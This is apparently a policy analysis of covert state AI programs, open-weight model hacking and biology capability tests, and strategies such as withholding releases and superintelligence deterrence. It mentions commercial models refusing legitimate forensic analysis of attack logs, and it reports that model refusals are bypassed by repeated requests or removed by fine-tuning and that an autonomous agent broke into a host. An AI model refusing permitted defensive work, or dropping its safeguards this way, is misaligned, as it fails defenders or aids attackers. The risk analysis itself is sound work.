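The second part was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 sequential steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading closed model even at release. AISI gives more weight to the narrow tasks because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks.

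Overall, AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months in hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Both estimates suggest that open models are slightly further behind in hacking than in general ability, where Epoch AI found a lag of four months.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A covert program would run the model on its own machines and would need only a few. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. At the speed assumed earlier for DeepSeek-R1, those chips could complete about 14 such runs a day.

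Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 just before the company released its weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers the same simulated network and a second test, ExploitBench. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. A complete attack lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. In the table, the American models' ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's lack of complete attacks come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

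| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | ExploitBench score | Complete attacks, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 11 | 24% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 17 | 32% | 0 |
| Leading American models (closed) | 28.5 | 76% | 20 |

Kimi K3 was much closer to the leaders in general tests than in these. The Decoder speculates that distillation may explain the difference. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as an American official alleges, Kimi would have learned little about hacking from them, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests.

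In other tests, open models also did well on routine hacking and badly on the hardest problems. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open models but solved nothing in the most difficult set. The AI company Reflection used 50 of Irregular's challenges to compare its open-weight model, Beam, with others. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the two best models solved 31 of the 50. No model solved more than six of the 14 hard challenges, and only one model solved the single expert challenge.

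### What a network without defenders can show

AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Their simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones because nobody monitors it, no security software gets in the way, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also built in a route to the goal, and a real network may not have one.

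We can therefore learn more from a failure in such a simulation than from a success. A model that can't get through an undefended network on its own would probably do worse against a defended one. But AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open models, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The tests also measure models working alone, whereas a state's hackers could take over where the model got stuck and then let it continue.

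Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With so few runs, Kimi's true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, a criminal gang that doesn't care whom it robs could attack a hundred networks as weak as this one and expect to succeed against about ten. An intelligence service that wants one particular ministry's files would be worse off, because its first failure might alert the defenders.

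AISI has since built a harder simulation with no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved it, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The strongest models in AISI's tests have always been closed. If these two are closed too, and open models stay six or seven months behind, a covert program could download an equally capable model around the middle of 2027.

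### Real software and real victims

Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix once its developers publish it, which may be before users receive the updated version. The model didn't have to discover the flaws, because the fixes pointed to them. It would only have to produce the attack before users got the update.

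This is compatible with Kimi K3's failure to complete any attack on Chrome, because GLM-5.3 is a different model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If distillation did hold Kimi K3 back, this kind of practice is a way round the problem, and a covert program could train a downloaded model the same way.

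Defenders use AI too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, the widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. In the long run, this makes software harder to attack and raises the skill an attacker needs. In the short run, every published fix also reveals a flaw that attackers may be able to exploit before users update. An NCSC official quoted in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) argued that attacks were likely to grow because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

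Early in November, British officials said experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency explains in Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that attackers combine security-testing software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The two statements may differ because of a delay in reporting, or because the first was about attacks of every kind.

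The NCSC does not say how many of these attackers used open models, so open models may account for only part of the rise. It also says that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave typical attackers more speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost, but no new abilities. Some criminals were interested in open models, however. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's restrictions.

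Matching open models is therefore enough to attack organisations that leave known weaknesses unfixed. We can be highly confident of this because the Firefox test used real software and the attacks the NCSC describes have already happened. Criminals gain the most, since they can choose the weakest victims. A state could use the same models to attack many more targets with its existing staff.

It is much less clear that an open model is enough against a well-defended target. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states, with money, expertise and good training data, would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations before 2027. Such states already employ skilled hackers, who would use an open model as an assistant. The tests described here measure models working alone against simulated networks, so they provide little evidence of how much a model would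 help a skilled team against active defenders.

### Better than experts on paper

In the most recent biology comparison of open models, Reflection gave Beam and 12 others four tests written by specialists, with questions about laboratory methods, research problems and experiments that had gone wrong. In three of the tests, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. As a result, guessing rarely earns credit and even specialists score low.

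| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology | 107 | 21% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the human-pathogen test, which focuses on organisms that biosecurity specialists consider possible weapons. The lowest-scoring model got 48.3%. The comparison is approximate because on some tests each expert answered a selection of questions from their own field. But the differences are large, and each model covers all these fields.

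The models also did some design work on a computer. On one task, planning how to order and reassemble ten pieces of DNA, 11 of the 13 models found an acceptable design for every piece in at least one of three attempts. They did worse on a test of getting past DNA suppliers' safety checks, where the best model averaged 46%. Nobody ordered or built any DNA, so neither result shows that the designs would have worked.

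A model's knowledge is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can extract it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biological experience difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

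Of the participants with AI, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help, so these users were not getting the best results the models could produce. But the sample was small. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered all the written tests, and 47 others did the programming tasks.

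### The same models at the bench

Laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn by reading, such as keeping cells free of contamination and seeing whether they are healthy. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps with these skills. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. They used a harmless virus. A randomly chosen 77 of them had the internet and the leading closed models, without the models' usual safety filters, while the other 76 had the internet with AI blocked.

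Four novices with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. Among novices with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, but that difference could be chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

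The trial is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. The 4.16-fold gain on computer-based tasks came from models of the same generation, and the uncertainty ranges of the two results do not overlap, though the results measure different things. In mid-2025, then, AI helped novices much more with answering questions than with doing laboratory work.

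The strongest open models are now well ahead of anything the trial's participants used, and people may also have become better at using AI. But the trial gave everyone an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, including the harmless virus's components. A real novice would have to obtain all of this without attracting attention, and a chatbot can't physically receive the materials for them.

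Reflection's own trial is newer but far less informative. Reflection asked 20 people without a scientific education to spend five hours planning how to recreate a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, while one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially improves what novices can do. The trial doesn't support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group without AI, and one high score among ten people could be luck or a sign that Kimi can help some novices.

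Few developers have run even a small trial of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven leading AI companies, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, and one group could use only the internet.

Reflection also considers only how much a new model adds to the open models already available. By that standard, it rates Beam's effect on biological risk as limited. But small additions can add up. If each new model were 5% more helpful to an attacker than the last, no single release would look important, but the tenth would be 63% more helpful than the model people had at the start. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says it is still unclear how much an open model adds to published genetic sequences and ordinary search tools.

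### Can developers remove the danger before release?

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and close accounts. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reported that Anthropic had found unnamed people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, including by asking for help making a virus more harmful. Anthropic could see these requests because Claude runs on its service, but only the user can see what happens on a downloaded model.

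The main safeguard left is to train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, and many open models refuse very little. Reflection tested the 13 models on 398 high-risk biological requests that they should refuse. Beam refused about 65% of them, Muse Glimmer 77% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B 61%, while none of the other ten refused more than 36%. Safeguards against hacking are no stronger. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks but complied after a few repeated attempts, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it.

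Training a model to refuse harmful requests is only a minor obstacle to a state. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed that the attacker could train AI models, collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on compute, a description that would fit many covert state programs. With some extra training, the model stopped refusing almost entirely and kept its general abilities.

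Wallace and colleagues then trained it further on biology and gave it a web browser. The resulting model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of their own biology tests and lower on the others. It answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI decided that gpt-oss would add only slightly to the risk from existing open models, and released it. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same training, so their study probably underestimates how dangerous those models could become.

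A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous information. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several other biological collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained on the full collections. The two did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no clear effect. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed a subject completely.

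Wallace and colleagues add that the same finding may be mildly reassuring. If having half as much biology in the training data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by adding more back. Reflection filtered Beam's training data for personal information and sexual content, and says future models will have filters for particular harms. Beam got the highest score on the human-pathogen test.

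Removing all the dangerous information from a model's training data is difficult because much of what a weapon-maker needs to know is ordinary medical research. A user can also give the model documents that were filtered out, and a state laboratory probably has them. Filtering should therefore hinder novices, who don't know what is missing, more than a covert state program.

Delaying an open model's release gives defenders some time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security companies early access. Two weeks is short compared with the time defenders already have because open models lag closed ones by about six months.

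### What would a state's own experts gain?

The trials tested novices, but a covert state program would employ biologists. Experts need less help because they already know most of what a model can tell them, but they can also use the help better. Hong and colleagues suggest that people with training can recognise a model's mistakes and ask it precise questions, while novices often can't do either. We therefore can't use a trial of beginners to estimate a state's uplift, or even to judge whether it would be larger or smaller than theirs.

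Anthropic's assessments of its closed models are the closest evidence. According to Zhang, the company said in February 2026 that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Later, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it probably could not help them design entirely new weapons. It judged Mythos 5.1 similarly, and believes that model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon but could not replace rare experts.

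These models are closed, but open ones may not be far behind. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched on one index of general ability. A model with strong general ability can still be weak in a particular field, as Kimi K3's poor hacking results show. But Kimi K3 was the best of the 13 open models on two of Reflection's four biology tests, and SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in biology. A state can therefore probably download a model that gives close to the level of help that worried Anthropic, or will be able to within months.

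The Soviet Union built its biological weapons without AI, and a modern state with good laboratories could make a known weapon without it too. An open model would mainly save such a state time and perhaps let it use fewer specialists, which might matter a great deal to a secret program because any specialist could defect.

For a state that wants a known biological weapon, parity in AI is probably more than enough, and most of the danger comes from the state's laboratories. A weapon unlike any existing one would probably require more than today's open models can provide, if Anthropic is right that even its own models fall short. Parity gives novices expert-level answers, but there is no good evidence that it lets them succeed in the lab. All three judgments are less certain than those about hacking. Researchers can test a cyberattack on real software and count real incidents, while in biology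 they have to rely on harmless substitutes, written plans and AI models that are more than a year out of date. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also warns that automated laboratories could make the physical work easier, and knowing the right answer would then matter much more.

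## Does a program content with parity need to be secret?

Step 2 of the parity argument is that a program satisfied with published methods and models doesn't need to be secret. If so, anyone who discovers a hidden AI program can assume its owners want to get ahead. Otherwise, some hidden programs are only copying, and open research helps them directly.

### What a free-rider can do in public

Some of the developers closest to the open frontier are well-known companies that publish model weights under their own names. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot kept releasing models through more than a year and a half of speculation that Beijing would stop them.

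A government agency that downloads Chinese open-weight models attracts little attention, because many companies do the same. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the United States had neither banned these models outright nor put their makers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

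A downloaded model also keeps working when politics change, because it runs on the user's own machines and nobody else can switch it off. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence for giving any foreign person access to two of Anthropic's closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

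An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep its data private without hiding that it has the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026. Its staff needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models they tried refused to read real attack commands. They used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 instead, and the evidence never left their own computers. A state agency could use the same model just as privately and openly acknowledge having it.

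Hiding a whole program is much riskier. In *Seeking The Bomb*, a review of the political scientist Vipin Narang's book on how states have pursued nuclear weapons, Switzer (2024) reports that ten states tried to build them in secret and only South Africa succeeded. Narang told MIT News that Syria was within weeks of finishing a hidden reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007. A state that can legally download what it wants has no good reason to take such risks.

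### States that hid programs far behind the leaders

The nuclear cases also count against step 2, because the countries running these programs were not trying to overtake anyone. South Africa built a few bombs in the 1980s, about four decades after the United States, and they could not have put it ahead of the superpowers. Narang argues that states hide their programs when stronger countries might attack or sanction them and no powerful ally will protect them. Major powers could build their bombs openly because nobody could stop them.

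Switzer considers Narang's theory a useful rule of thumb, not a testable model. Public AI models can also be downloaded legally, unlike nuclear weapons. But a state under sanctions may be unable to buy the chips to run them legally. Commey notes that the United States relaxed its rules for some exports to China in January 2026 but still requires licences for many advanced chips. A state that can't buy chips legally may have to hide smuggled ones, even if it runs only public models on them.

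The largest open models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so Commey warns that being able to download a model is very different from being able to use it.

An agreement could give every state the same reason to hide such a program. Under Plan A, an undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever it was used for. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone who followed Moonshot's advice for Kimi K3 would exceed the limit of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents, unless each chip had no more than a quarter of an H100's capacity. A program that trained a new model to match today's best open models would also exceed the draft's training limit.

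### Hiding the use of a public model

A government may be willing to let others know which model it uses but want to hide what it uses the model for. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data and models involved in diplomatic, intelligence and security work. It adds that AI companies face commercial and contractual pressure not to disclose failures in this work.

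*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) explains when states keep military capabilities secret in peacetime. Revealing a capability can bring political advantages, but it helps an opponent prepare. States are therefore more willing to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and the opponent may not be able to counter it.

By this reasoning, a state would lose little by admitting that its hackers use GLM-5.3, since anyone can download it. It would lose much more by naming the software flaw the model had found, because the target could then fix it. The state would therefore hide its target but not its data centre.

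Step 2 is therefore weakest for intelligence and weapons work, where even a program using only public technology has something to conceal. Searching for hidden chips would not reveal such a program, but a whistleblower might.

### Aims that need a lead

Parity can be enough if a program needs only a fixed level of capability to achieve its aim, but usually not if it needs better AI than an opponent has.

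| Aim | Is parity with open models enough? | What the program would most need to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing intercepted messages | Probably | The sources and targets |
| Breaking into a network with known, unfixed flaws | Yes | The operation |
| Making a known biological weapon | Probably, for a state with good laboratories | The laboratory |
| Attacking software that defenders have checked with the same models | Usually not | The better model or method |
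| Gaining a large military advantage over a rival with similar AI | No, unless it has many more chips or uses them better | The whole program |

A small advantage over open models can matter much more when attacking software that has been checked and fixed than when attacking unfixed software. Suppose an open model can find 60 of the 100 flaws in a program. If the program's developers have used the model and fixed all 60, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. An attacker whose private model finds 10% more flaws, those 60 and six others, has six ways in and may need only one.

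Real defenders are slower than this because, as Commey points out, a fix protects nobody until developers have tested it and users have installed it. If users had installed only half of the fixes, the attacker with the public model would still have 30 flaws to choose from. So an aim that needs only a fixed level of capability today may need a lead later, once defenders have caught up with the public models.

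Military advantage is inherently relative. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that much better AI could give one state weapons that overwhelm its rivals, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure or sensors that reveal every submarine. They add that a country's power would depend on how many chips it has as well as how capable its models are. A state could therefore gain an advantage by running a public model on far more chips than its rival, although that many chips would be hard to hide.

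### Why a bid for dominance invites sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would try to disable such a project before it succeeded, because a state that built superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it kept control and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

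Rivals could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training runs or bribe insiders. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally bomb data centres or threaten other targets.

This gives an ambitious program the strongest reason to hide. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the prospect of one state dominating the others would push each side towards extreme secrecy, and that a state might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced.

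Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such a project could protect itself. Satellites could easily see a giant data centre, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. These obstacles apply to a project with one of the world's largest clusters. A program with a few thousand chips would be easier to hide, but it would need an enormous advance that others lacked to threaten anyone's survival.

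In principle, the threat of sabotage applies only to ambitious projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose treating fully automated AI research as a clear reason for sabotage. A program that runs downloaded models for routine work falls well short of that threshold, which supports step 2.

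Rivals, however, may not be able to tell a program content with parity from one trying to get ahead. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the limits on AI development are unclear and that states can't monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some ambiguity helps deterrence and that continuing talks can reduce it.

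Secrecy is usually a poor defence against this mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that refuses inspections and fortifies its project gives others good evidence that its intentions are hostile. A program at parity could instead show inspectors that it runs only public models. Inspectors might learn how to attack the site but would find few technical secrets to steal. Fear of sabotage is therefore a weak reason for such a program to hide, unless its owners are planning something more ambitious.

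### Preparing for a later dash

Narang calls it hedging when a state stops short of building a nuclear weapon but makes it quicker to build one later. Japan and West Germany developed large civilian nuclear industries partly for this reason. They did so openly, which suggests that a state could also prepare for an AI dash in public. Commercial data centres, experienced engineers and a good knowledge of open models would all help in a dash while having ordinary uses in the meantime.

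A state might want to make preparations that are harder to explain, such as reserving chips that an agreement requires it to declare or saving a more efficient training method for later. Until it uses them, the program's best model might be no better than anyone else's.

The threat of sabotage makes this preparation more valuable. Hendrycks and Khoja write that, in most projections, fully automated research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to disrupt it. A state that had quietly gathered its chips, staff and methods in advance could give rivals less time to notice its dash for superintelligence and respond.

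One could defend step 2 by saying that such a program was never content with parity. That makes the step true but much less useful, because an inspector can test how good a hidden program's model is but not whether its owners will be satisfied with it next year.

### Whom does withholding a model delay?

If open models help a state's secret work, their developers might consider withholding the next one. Commey's mathematical model compares how long this delays sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, with how long it delays defenders, including the many people and organisations that protect software. Each group looks for an adequate substitute, which it might build, steal, distil or download from another company.

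In the model, each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment. If the rate is λ a year, the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative assumptions.

With them, about 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after one year. An adversary would get one before a defender 58% of the time.

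Commey also adds up how much access each group gets over time, counting earlier access as more valuable. If ρ is the rate at which the value of later access declines, the total is:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Commey sets ρ to 0.35 a year, which gives a total of 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Permanent access from the first day would be worth 2.86. Withholding the model therefore gives adversaries an advantage equivalent to about two months of immediate access.

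A always rises with λ, so restriction favours adversaries exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. This result concerns only access and does not mean that the developer should release the model. A public release also helps amateur attackers who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can recall it. Under all of Commey's baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else. Commey warns against treating that figure as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum that the calculation allows.

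A state that relies on open releases would plausibly wait about a year. Open models lag by six to ten months, and absorbing a release takes another three, for a total of nine to thirteen months. Commey cautions that the lag between releases is not the same as the time a particular group needs to get a usable substitute.

The model also fits such a state less well because it assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, but a state and a defender waiting for the same open model can both download it on the same day. Whoever has enough chips and staff will benefit first. A state agency with 64 spare chips could start using Kimi K3 immediately, while a small hospital's security team might never be able to run it. A covert program that had to hide its chips might lose some of this advantage.

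A state that already has an adequate model loses nothing when a developer withholds a similar one. Commey argues that withholding then only deprives defenders, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough amateur misuse or other lasting harm.

### If the open releases stop

One company's decision not to release has a limited effect because others may release something similar. A general end to open releases would have a larger effect because it would remove one of a group's independent routes to a substitute. In Commey's model, the group's rate is the sum of the rates for all those routes. The table illustrates this with a made-up split of the baseline rates.

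| Group | Rate from open releases | Rate from other routes | Average wait now | Average wait after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that also steals models and does research | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.05 years | 2 years |
| State that mostly free-rides | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.05 years | 10 years |
| Defenders | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.43 years | 5 years |

The two states advance equally fast while open releases continue. If the releases stop, the free-riding state falls behind defenders, while the state with other routes gets further ahead of them. So a stop would most harm the program that the parity argument describes, and it might help a more capable state against its targets.

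After a stop, a program would still have the models it had already downloaded. If its aim needed only a fixed level of capability, and those models had reached it, the stop would come too late. A program trying to keep up with its rivals would soon notice the loss, because closed companies would continue to improve their models.

If open releases ended, a free-riding program would have to do its own research, steal models or distil closed ones through disguised accounts. Theft and disguised accounts require secrecy, and its own research might too. If it had never done research, it would also risk the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described. Ending open releases could therefore give some programs a reason to hide that they didn't have before.

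China could cut off much of the supply. Officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). After a proposal for new export controls in the autumn, The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) judged that Beijing was letting the releases continue while making clear that it could stop them. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

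If only Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, free-riders would still have American and European ones. But in early December, the best American open model trailed the closed leader by nearly three months more than the best Chinese one did. Restrictions on overseas access would also affect foreign programs much more than a Chinese one, since China's agencies could still use models that its companies no longer released abroad.
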